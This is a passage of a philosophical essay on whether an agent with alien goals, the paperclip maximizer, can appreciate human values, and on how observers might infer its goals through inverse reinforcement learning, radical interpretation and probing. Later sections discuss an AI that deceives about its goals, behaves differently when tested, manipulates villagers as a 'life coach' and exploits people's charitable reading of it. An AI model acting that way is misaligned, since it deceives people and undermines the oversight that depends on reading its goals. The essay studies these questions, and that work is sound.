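Anscombe's examples may not show anything about which goals can exist. That depends on what kind of truth the guise of the good is supposed to be. In *All for the Good*, Oderberg (2015) notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is a conceptual truth about agency, a metaphysical truth or a deep fact about human nature. If it is a fact about human nature, we can't infer anything about machines from it. If it is a conceptual truth, it restricts what we may call a "desire" or an "action". We would then have to say that the machine is disposed to produce paperclips, not that it wants them, but it would still turn the Earth into paperclips.

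Oderberg himself takes the metaphysical view. He holds that it is good for a living thing to fulfil the tendencies that belong to its nature, which for human beings include tendencies toward knowledge and friendship. This account doesn't obviously exclude a paperclip maximizer either. If a living creature had a natural tendency to make paperclips, making them would apparently be good for it. But the account may not apply to a machine, since a machine is not alive.

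Quinn's example of the radio man suggests that an agent can plan without reasons, though a defender of the guise of the good could still argue that it needs them. The man will cross a room to reach a radio, so he can fit means to an end in which he sees nothing good. A machine could presumably do the same on a much larger scale. I therefore think an agent can have goals that fail Anscombe's demand, even though people can't appreciate those goals.

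Anyone who knows about the radio man can predict that he will turn on a radio left within his reach, even if they see no appeal in doing so. Interpreting him charitably, by assuming that he must see something good in what he does, may mislead them, because they will look for an attraction he doesn't feel. There is no appeal for them to appreciate, since the radio man himself doesn't see radios as worth turning on. If a paperclip maximizer is like him, a person who cannot see the appeal of paperclips has not failed to understand anything about the machine.

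## Can an outsider grasp a value before holding it?

Unlike the man who turns on radios, most people see something good in what they pursue and have words for it. A soldier who stays at his post might say that leaving would have been cowardly. "Cowardly" is a thick concept, as are "cruel", "courageous" and Boswell's "charitable". Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate but describe very little. A woman who hears only that her neighbour did something wrong can't guess whether he stole a bicycle or broke a promise, but if she hears that he did something cruel, she knows that somebody probably suffered.

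Thick concepts, such as cruelty, both describe and evaluate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, this combination has interested philosophers since the mid-twentieth century, partly because it bears on whether facts and values are distinct. It also bears on what an outsider can learn. A visitor who doesn't care whether anyone is cruel might still learn which acts people call cruel. He could then predict some of their judgments without sharing their value or even appreciating it.

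### Learning what "cruel" picks out

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that grasping a value before holding it is harder than it looks. His opponents were non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. A non-cognitivist is likely to split "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. If this split is possible, an outsider can learn the description alone and use it to classify new acts.

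A neutral description of cruelty is hard to find. The visitor hears people call it cruel to drown a kitten, to mock a boy's stammer, and to let a prisoner go on hoping for a pardon that will never come. He guesses that cruel acts are the ones that cause pain, but dentists cause pain without being cruel. He tries "unnecessary pain", but then he has to decide what would make pain necessary, and people who agree about every neutral fact can disagree about that. McDowell thinks no neutral description will fit. In his view, cruel acts do have something in common, but only someone with an idea of why cruelty matters can see it. Simon Blackburn, who disagrees, named this supposed lack of a neutral pattern "shapelessness".

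McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, supports the idea with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes the correct numbers up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and won't admit to a mistake. His answers up to 1000 were consistent with his having understood the instruction. McDowell concludes that we should not picture understanding a rule as a mechanism in the head that reliably produces right answers. If this picture fails even for arithmetic, there is no reason to assume that people use "kind" or "cruel" by following a formula. McDowell thinks that anyone who wrote down a code of conduct, however subtle, would eventually meet cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Following Stanley Cavell, he attributes people's agreement about many new cases to the interests and feelings they share.

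However, McDowell accepts that someone could predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration or disgust, so the visitor need not disapprove of cruelty himself. He denies only that someone could make such predictions without even trying to make sense of those feelings.

Bernard Williams reached a similar position in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate how people will use a thick concept without sharing their values, but only if she imagines their point of view and grasps what he called the concept's "evaluative point". For example, an anthropologist can learn which acts the people she studies would call blasphemous, though she would not call anything blasphemous herself. She doesn't need to believe in their gods, but it probably helps that she has related values of her own. If a vandalised grave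 upsets her, she can draw on that reaction to understand theirs, which the emotionless creature that Deonna and Teroni imagined could not do.

Blackburn replied to McDowell that we should expect shapelessness even if evaluating something is only reacting to it. For example, nobody can give a neutral description of everything that people find funny. People are complicated, and very different things can make them laugh, so funny things may have nothing in common except that people find them funny. If so, an outsider, such as a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, might learn to predict people's laughter by studying the people instead of the jokes.

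Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that if cruel acts had no pattern, nobody could learn the word "cruel" from a limited number of examples. Children do learn it, so there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. McDowell could answer that children pick up the word because they already react much as their parents do. But these reactions depend on how human brains work, and an outsider who saw enough of them could learn what triggers them. The outsider might need far more examples than a child, as language models do.

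McDowell could still object that predicting reactions is not the same as knowing when a word is correct. An outsider can learn to predict that an angry player will call a referee's decision cruel and take it back an hour later. But suppose two thoughtful people disagree about whether it would be cruel to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. The outsider may predict everything both will say, and which side will win more people over, and still have no view about who is right.

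Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, try to keep description and evaluation separate while accepting much of what McDowell says about outsiders. They offer two kinds of analysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* would class as reductive. In the first, someone who calls a distribution of wealth "just" is saying that it is good and that certain features of how it distributes wealth make it good, without specifying those features. In the second, which suits courage, someone who calls an act "courageous" is saying that it is good because the person doing it accepts a risk of harm for the sake of something that matters more than the harm.

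Applying this definition of courage requires judging what matters more, so a neutral description of the act is not enough. But the judgement uses only thin concepts. An outsider who knew how a community ranks life, reputation and the safety of its children could work out which risks it would consider courageous, without any special feeling for courage. A paperclip maximizer could use the community's ranking to predict what people would say, and its own ranking to decide what to do.

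### Seeing what a kind person sees

Someone can know which acts are kind without appreciating kindness. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what other people's feelings require of her, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. Seeing that somebody needs comfort is her whole reason for comforting him, and she doesn't also need to want a good reputation.

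Suppose two guests at a party notice a man standing alone and embarrassed, and only one goes over to talk to him. McDowell denies that both guests saw the same thing and only one of them cared. If one guest had seen exactly what the other saw and been unmoved, he argues, what they saw could not fully explain why the other went over. Following Aristotle, he allows that the guest who stayed away may have seen in a way what the kind guest saw, but a desire to do something else clouded his appreciation of it.

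McDowell also holds that a virtuous person does not weigh every consideration. When courage requires her to stay, she does not count the danger as a reason to leave, even an outweighed one. In his word, her reasons for staying have "silenced" it. Someone who stays while fighting an urge to run does the right thing, but he doesn't see the situation quite as she does.

If McDowell is right, fully appreciating a value includes being moved by it, so no outsider can fully appreciate a value before holding it. McDowell acknowledges the obvious objection that perception tells us how the world is, and that moving someone to act also takes a desire. Also, if the only evidence that the second guest saw less is that he stayed where he was, the party example fits equally well with the view that he saw everything and didn't care. But both accounts allow for partial appreciation, and most people who come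 to hold a new value presumably start with that.

### Working toward a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire a value "aspiration". Her best-known example is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. If she only wanted an easy grade, her reason would be ordinary. But she wants to value the music for its own sake and doesn't yet, so she cannot give a music lover's reason, and she would be dissatisfied with any reason she can give in full.

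Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* introduces a new kind of reason to explain why taking the music class is rational. A proleptic reason has one side that makes sense to the student now and another that only her future self will fully understand. To keep herself listening, she might promise herself chocolate, compete with a classmate or picture herself as a cultured person. These motives help her, but she knows they are not what music is really for. If she finished the course and still listened only for the chocolate, she would think she had failed.

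The student has noticed that her appreciation of music is defective, so she must already have some idea of what she is missing. Perhaps a tune once held her attention, or she has watched a friend listen. Someone who had never glimpsed any value in music could take the same class, but only as a gamble or an act of trust.

Proleptic reasons might therefore be ordinary reasons after all, if the student simply wants whatever her friend gets from music and takes the class to get it. Callard replies that learning to value something in a new way is not a means of satisfying values one already has. A woman who has come to love Schubert would hardly describe this as fulfilling her old wish to be like her friend. But that wish may still have made enrolling rational, even if it doesn't describe the result.

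*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book on aspiration, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Real students usually enjoy something about music from the beginning and try to get more of it, which is much less mysterious. Walter would fit Callard's description better than these students do. He could respect music, see that his appreciation of it is poor, and sign up for the class without having enjoyed any of it. He might also attend every lesson and still feel nothing, because a person needs the capacity for a pleasure as well as a reason to pursue it.

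### Experiences nobody can assess in advance

Unlike a music class, which a student can drop after two weeks, the choices that interest L. A. Paul allow no trial. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula appears at midnight and offers to turn you into a vampire. You have a few moments to decide and will never get another chance. You have already talked to his followers, who are charming and think the choice is easy.

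According to the usual theory of rational choice, you should estimate how good each outcome would be for you, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul thinks you can't do this when deciding whether to become a vampire, for two reasons. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you can't work out how good you would find it. Becoming a vampire would also change what you want. You might find drinking blood revolting now but love it as a vampire, and the theory doesn't specify which preference to use. Paul thinks real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, can be similar.

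The followers' testimony helps with prediction. If every new vampire is delighted, you can expect to be delighted too. But their delight may result from the bite rather than from discovering something good. A pill that turned people into paperclip maximizers would also produce people who were glad to have taken it, or who at least wanted everyone else to make paperclips. Pearce's blind man has the same difficulty persuading his tribe that sight matters, though sighted readers believe him because they already value sight.

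Paul suggests deciding based on whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like, instead of estimating how much you would enjoy them. This would make some transformative choices rational, but only for someone who already values this kind of discovery. It gives anyone else no reason to accept Dracula's offer. An agent that wanted only paperclips would consider becoming a vampire if vampires made more paperclips, though the prospect of changed goals would normally count against becoming one.

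Some transformations happen gradually rather than through a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can change people through small steps, such as smiling at somebody or having coffee with her, that are not transformative on their own. Each step may appeal to values the person has at the time, even if he would have found the final result incomprehensible at the start. This is probably a more common way of acquiring a value than Dracula's, and it makes related values more important, because there has to be one for each step.

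### Goals adopted for an evening

Games let people take on a goal without keeping it. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a game designer gives players goals and abilities as well as an environment. In *Précis of Games*, he describes players immersing themselves in this designed agency and adopting its goals for a while.

Nguyen distinguishes people who play because they want to win from people who play because they want the struggle. People ordinarily make an effort because they want to reach a goal, but someone who plays for the struggle gets herself to want to win so that she can make the effort. She has to really want to win during the game, because a chess player who didn't care about being checkmated would have nothing to struggle against. When the game is over, she can give up the goal without damage to her lasting values. Nguyen calls such a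 goal a disposable end.

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is an AI that makes paperclips and eventually uses up the whole universe to make them. Someone who starts playing after dinner may still be playing at midnight, pleased at every jump in the number of paperclips and annoyed at every shortage of wire. On Nguyen's account, she is motivated by paperclips for those few hours and isn't merely pretending to want them.

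She still hasn't learned to appreciate paperclips as a paperclip maximizer would, if it appreciated them at all. The game would be just as absorbing if it were about thumbtacks. She likes the challenge, and perhaps watching a number grow, both of which she valued before she started playing. Her case shows that someone can be moved by a goal for a time because it serves a value she already holds, even if she sees nothing good in what the goal aims at.

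Elisabeth Camp, in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, points out that disposable ends are common outside games too. People take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or to meet others. But a player who wants a struggle often has to stop thinking about why she began, and Camp doubts that people always control such changes as well as Nguyen assumes. His account relies on a stable self that adopts the goal and later drops it, and she thinks human agency is more fluid. If she is right, temporary goals are riskier than they look. A man who takes up running to lose weight may end up running through injuries long after he has lost the weight.

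### Making sense of an emotion

People can also try to understand a value through the emotions of those who hold it. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) argues that empathy, by which she means imagining someone's perspective in an emotionally charged way, lets people directly grasp another person's emotion as intelligible. She argues that they cannot get this kind of understanding in any other way.

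Suppose Walter's brother refuses to give a speech at a wedding. Walter can know that fear of public speaking is common, that his brother has it, and that his brother will invent an excuse because of it. But if Walter imagines himself standing in front of two hundred silent people, the room may begin to look threatening, and fear may seem the natural response. Seeing how the fear makes sense in this way is humane understanding. It is close to appreciation but doesn't require agreement, since Walter may still conclude that the guests are friendly and there is nothing to be afraid of.

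For this, Walter needs a good imagination, but he also has to be capable of fear, and something about an audience has to be able to look frightening to him. He may have more trouble with Ines's grief over a broken wrist, since he has to replace the piano with something he would miss. In *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*, Bailey herself asks how far this kind of imagination can reach. It would presumably not reach a creature that felt joy at the sight of paperclips. A person could imagine both the joy and the paperclips, but would not see the paperclips as something to rejoice at. And Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer would have no emotion for a person to make sense of.

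### What argument can do

Someone who holds a value can also argue for it. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams sets a limit on what such an argument can show. He holds that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with the person's "subjective motivational set". This set includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, none of which has to be selfish.

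The connection depends on the facts and not just on what the person believes. If a man wants a gin and tonic and the bottle in front of him contains petrol, he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. The person also doesn't have to know in advance what his motivations support. He may find out by deliberating, which for Williams includes much more than choosing means to ends. A man who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. Imagining a plan in more detail may also make him lose his desire for it or discover a new desire.

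Williams takes his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insists he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motivations would never lead him to enlist. His family might still say there is a reason for him to enlist. Williams calls this an external reason statement and suspects that all such statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

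Williams's argument starts from the idea that a reason must be capable of explaining why somebody acts. The bare fact that there is a reason for Owen to enlist could not explain his enlisting, because the reason is supposed to hold even if he has no motive to enlist. His coming to believe that there is such a reason could explain it, but the belief would have to give him a new motivation. A moving speech from his family would not be enough, because he would have to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. Williams argues that Owen can deliberate only from the motivations he already has. If those led him to the army, he would have had an internal reason all along, and if they don't, he has nothing else to deliberate from.

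Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's argument doesn't rule out reasons that hold for every rational agent. If being rational involved being moved by certain principles, every rational agent would have something in its motivational set for a moral argument to connect with. But somebody would still have to identify those principles and explain why a planner as good as a paperclip maximizer has to be moved by them. McDowell objected in 1995 that Owen might come to see his situation correctly through something like a conversion, and not by reasoning from his old motivations. This would allow external reasons to be true, but it wouldn't provide a way to argue Owen into the army.

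Williams leaves the boundary vague, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". This makes his limit less severe for human beings, who have so many desires, loyalties and emotional habits that a patient friend can often find one to start from. Callard thinks her music student still falls outside the limit, since proleptic reasons are not internal. But even the student has a partial grasp of music to build on, while a paperclip maximizer would have only its desire for paperclips. Williams allows people to call someone cruel even if his motivations give him no reason to be kind, so they could truthfully call the maximizer cruel, but they could not call it irrational.

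In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky comes to a similar conclusion by thinking about how minds work. He considers all the minds that one could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are around two to the power of a trillion, so a claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. This argument is suggestive at best, because the number doesn't matter if something about being a mind guarantees that the claim is true. For example, no mind can break the laws of physics.

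Yudkowsky has a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting possible minds. Suppose a mind accepts an argument at a particular moment, and a transistor in it puts out +3 volts as a result. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At that moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind rejects the argument. For the argument to convince it anyway, something nobody built in would have to appear and stop the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that being compelling is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves.

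Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that could look over the AI's program and overrule the bad parts. But the program is the AI, not a set of instructions given to it. If part of the program reviews the rest, the engineers or an earlier part of the program put it there. One reader suggested giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what people think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while it made that judgement, and where the code came from. The reader replied that other code might have written it, in a way no human could follow. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the result would be good.

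The argument applies to factual beliefs too. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a mind that uses Laplace's rule adds one to the count of each colour and gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. Yudkowsky says that another mind could start with a different belief about the barrel, follow the laws of probability just as strictly, and arrive at 2/7. Removing every assumption from both minds would not settle the disagreement, because what remained would be unable to respond to arguments.

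It is fair to object that this makes moral arguments no worse off than scientific ones, and that people who expect a superintelligence to discover morality were only ever talking about capable minds. But a mind can reject moral arguments without becoming less capable. If the grey man makes it reject good arguments about barrels, it will predict the balls badly and plan poorly in any world where such things matter. If he makes it accept every fact about what people feel and will do, and blocks only the step from those facts to sparing them, none of its predictions need to get worse. A paperclip maximizer could learn from a moral argument which threats would make the speaker give in, while continuing to pursue its original goal.

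## How well can one agent read another's goals?

*Goal transparency* is the extent to which another agent can correctly identify an agent's terminal goals. It depends on the observer and the available evidence as well as on the agent. We know what the paperclip maximizer wants because the people who imagined it chose its goal, but someone who came across an unfamiliar machine would have to find out. Predicting an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goals. An observer might predict that the two carpenters will both spend Saturday sawing planks and still not know which of them only wants a table.

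People often seem to read each other's goals by finding something similar in themselves. If that were the only way, people and a very alien agent could not read each other's goals. Computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour have found that an observer must add something to the evidence, but it need not be the goal itself.

### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a numerical reward to each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an agent's choices and infers a reward function that would explain them. The reward stands for whatever the agent is after, which need not involve pleasure. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model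 how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward function that would make them behave competently. Engineers have since used the method to guide self-driving cars in places where the cars have not driven before.

Identifying another agent's goal is easier when the observer already has a list of possible goals. *GRAIL* (2026) deals with this problem, called goal recognition, in which a program sees part of a sequence of actions and picks the goal on the list that best explains it. The program can only succeed if the right goal is on the list, and people who drew up the list from their own concerns would probably leave out goals very unlike their own, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

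Without a list, many reward functions will fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because a function that gives every action the same reward fits any behaviour, and because doubling all the rewards never changes what the agent should do. They consider this kind unavoidable but in some ways superficial. The second comes from limited evidence, and an observer can remove it by watching the agent in a few more environments. Offering the two carpenters a free table would be one such experiment. But the method assumes that the agent always does what is best for its goals.

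### Tea, coffee and habit

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which is everything that turns rewards into choices, including every bias and mistake. The observer sees only the choices and has to infer both parts.

Suppose an agent takes tea every time someone offers it tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

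| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| It wants coffee and chooses perversely | 0 | 1 | Picks the lower reward |
| It wants neither and follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards |

Watching more choices won't rule out the perverse explanation, that the agent picks what it wants less. If tea starts to cost ten pence and the agent still takes it, the obvious explanation is that it wants the tea more than the money. But it could also want coffee, want to get rid of its money, and have again picked the option it wanted less. In general, reversing all of an agent's preferences and also how it chooses leaves every choice the same. An explanation based on habit can likewise be extended to cover each new choice.

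Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they show that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. The perverse explanation adds little more than two minus signs. The habit explanation requires little more than a program that produces the agent's choices, and every explanation that fits must already contain enough information to produce them. So in any reasonable programming language, no explanation can be much shorter than the habit explanation.

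For people, the sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit, because it has to specify when and how far they depart from rationality. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to quantify each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture. Even without it, the result about reversed preferences means that an observer who relied only on simplicity could not tell whether a man who pulls his hand out of a fire wanted it out.

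Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Watching the agent would teach this observer nothing more, yet every possible goal still fits the agent's behaviour. The observer has only half of predictive understanding, because it doesn't know what in the agent's makeup causes that behaviour.

For some purposes, it is enough to predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, a forecaster can use either. A waiter who only has to guess the agent's next order doesn't need to know whether it really wants tea, but a friend who has promised to get it what it wants does. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to the friend's position to show that, whatever the friend does, the agent might have a goal for which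 the friend's loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

### What breaks the tie

Most people would dismiss the perverse explanation because they assume that agents usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions like this, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce them from observation alone. Since people often agree about what somebody wants, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

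Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the option's value. If the agent takes tea nine times out of ten, then

*e*^(value of tea) / *e*^(value of coffee) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

so tea is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to it than coffee. The assumption itself has excluded perversity and habit. To find exact values as well as differences, the observer needs a fixed point. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is enough to know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For the tea drinker, that might be leaving both cups on the tray.

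But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a man wants to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every morning. An observer who assumes his mistakes are random will become more and more confident that he would rather smoke. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss how much a wrong model of how people choose distorts the inferred goal. They cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors and better models led to smaller ones, but they don't expect anyone to have a perfect model.

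Under these assumptions, the observer has to know how the agent gets from its goals to its actions, but doesn't have to like tea. An engineer might know this about a machine whose goal is paperclips, even if she cares nothing for paperclips herself. She might even know it better than a creature that loved paperclips but planned differently from the machine.

### Charity toward a paperclip maximizer

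Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about language. Donald Davidson, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), considered an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language. What the speaker says depends on what he believes and on what his words mean, and the interpreter has to work out both at once. Davidson thought the interpreter should follow a principle of charity and assume that, by the interpreter's own standards, the speaker is largely consistent, right about the world and attracted to what is good. The philosopher Anita Avramides takes Davidson's lesson to be that charity is not optional. By contrast, McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that we need charity to ascribe beliefs. If we did, he argues, the traditional sceptical doubts about the external world and other minds could not arise.

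In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of his principles are especially relevant to goals. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to. Lewis expected the objection that this is only the interpreter's opinion, and replied that it would be no better to use an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold.

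In the improved version of Lewis's principle, one set of basic values should approximately explain both Karl's desires and the interpreter's, given their different beliefs. The principle doesn't require Karl to want exactly what the interpreter wants. Lewis also allows for upbringing, which may have taught Karl to like raw eel.

The Rationalization Principle excludes the perverse tea drinker and the creature of habit. But it doesn't exclude another of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, in which the agent chooses perfectly and wants to do exactly what it does in every situation, because such an agent has a good reason for everything it does. Charity counts against this explanation, because the interpreter has no such goal and knows nobody who does. Assumptions about which goals are likely can therefore help choose between explanations when assumptions about rationality can't.

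The same charity can mislead an interpreter when the goal is alien. Suppose a machine buys steelworks and fills one warehouse after another with paperclips. An interpreter who assumes that it shares her basic values will look for a purpose she recognises, such as preparing for a shortage. When no shortage comes, she may decide that the machine has a false belief about future demand, since Lewis's principle lets her ascribe understandable errors. Or she may conclude, as Anscombe might, that the machine doesn't want anything. Lewis, who took his principles from the common-sense theory of persons, also allowed that something might have no beliefs or desires. Neither conclusion would help her predict what the machine will do when it runs out of steel.

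A weaker form of charity would do better. She could assume that the machine reasons well and aims at some fairly stable state of the world, without assuming that she would see anything good in that state. This assumption allows the goal of making paperclips but excludes the goal of doing whatever one does. She would need to share some standards of reasoning with the machine, but not its values. The assumption would fail for an agent that really was perverse or had no stable goals.

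*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) extends Lewis's treatment of the man with mad pain to beliefs and desires. Each state of Karl, the person being interpreted, counts as the belief or desire that it usually is in others of his kind. Similarly, a faulty pocket calculator has a number in memory if its circuits are in the state that represents that number in other calculators of the same model. If people grouped a paperclip maximizer with helpful assistants of similar design, they might mistake its goal for a malfunctioning wish to help.

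Lewis accepted that two conflicting schemes might do equally well, and that Karl's attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever the schemes disagreed. Philosophers influenced by W. V. Quine go further and hold that there is never a single correct account of what a person means and believes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. If the same is true of goals, an observer may sometimes fail to identify an agent's goal because no further fact settles which goal the agent has.

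### Asking the agent and looking inside it

Asking an agent what it wants is usually quicker than inferring it from behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that it is far easier for a person to say she wants coffee at eight every morning than to show it by making coffee at eight for several days. But asking works only if the agent answers honestly. Lewis thought that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy, and he admitted that he didn't know how to state a matching principle for desires. A paperclip maximizer often has a reason to deceive, because it will say whatever leads to more paperclips. Its statements are also behaviour, so an observer needs assumptions about when it tells the truth.

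An agent that knows when people are testing it can also behave differently during the tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of tests may then fail to identify its goal, even if inverse reinforcement learning would identify the goal of an agent that ignored whether it was being watched.

Inspecting how an agent makes decisions can settle questions about its goals that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting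 him win and believe from his confidence that he will.

If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code which story is true. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But we would have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols inside a system get their meaning. It is worse for brains because they have no labels.

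*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid toward a goal square. The model's behaviour alone was hard to interpret. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but this may reflect a lack of skill rather than weaker commitment to the goal. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

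Arghal and colleagues then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map could help an observer distinguish an agent that is not pursuing a goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is. But the researchers had assigned the goal themselves and knew what to look for. The map also doesn't show whether reaching the square is a terminal goal for the model or something it does because of an instruction.

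### The paperclip maximizer as life coach

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Pearce also claimed that highly social, conscious beings understand the paperclip maximizer's mind better than it understands theirs. He pictured the machine as an obsessive rule-follower and said that people who met such an agent today would think of autism.

A commenter answered with a story in which a visitor to a village finds several dozen people making paperclips by hand from a spool of wire. The paperclip maximizer explains that it talked them into it, mostly by giving them advice on their personal problems in exchange, and that it has become the village's psychotherapist and life coach. It is useless with machinery and found the wire by chance, but it is very good at getting people to do what it wants.

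The story doesn't prove that such an agent is possible, but it shows that wanting only paperclips doesn't imply being bad with people. The coach has to identify what the villagers want. If a man asks whether he should move away, it must find out whether he wants to leave or only wants his brother to ask him to stay. It can learn the villagers' normative assumptions by listening to how they explain one another's behaviour, such as when they say that somebody was drunk and didn't mean it. These assumptions differ between cultures, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, so the coach may have to start again in the next village. If a villager's goal remains unclear, the coach can manage without knowing it, because it only needs to know which advice the villager will make paperclips in exchange for.

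Even if understanding takes more than prediction, that doesn't support Pearce's claim when it is applied to reading goals. The coach reads the villagers' goals without appreciating them, and the villagers can read the coach's without seeing anything good in paperclips.

Pearce has a stronger case about experience. If the coach feels nothing, it has no experience of what the villagers feel, while the villagers aren't missing any feeling of the coach's, since it has none. But this difference exists because there is less to understand about the coach, not because social minds have a special ability.

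The coach's goal is also much simpler than theirs, so they could easily read it if the coach were always as frank as it was with the visitor. A less frank coach could exploit their tendency to see it as a familiar kind of person. Pearce's comparison with autism may be an example of this tendency, since Lockwood's volunteers with more autistic traits did share other people's feelings, and Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer shares none. Someone in the thread pointed out that people can also talk to Eliza, an early chatbot, without noticing how alien it is.

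### How being readable can change a goal

An agent normally has an instrumental reason to keep its terminal goals, because if they changed, it would do less to achieve its current ones. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes exceptions that arise because other agents can see what an agent wants. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine with general intellectual ability, and its utility function specifies what it cares about.

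Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice foresees that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterward, so she treats it badly. If the machine could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises, she would trust it, and it might end up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer could form an alliance by each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to both objects. Each only has to be able to check what the other now wants, without seeing any appeal in the other's original goal.

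An agent can also change its goals to gain an advantage over others. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly cannot bear to receive less than $80, it will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, producing more of the paperclips it originally wanted.

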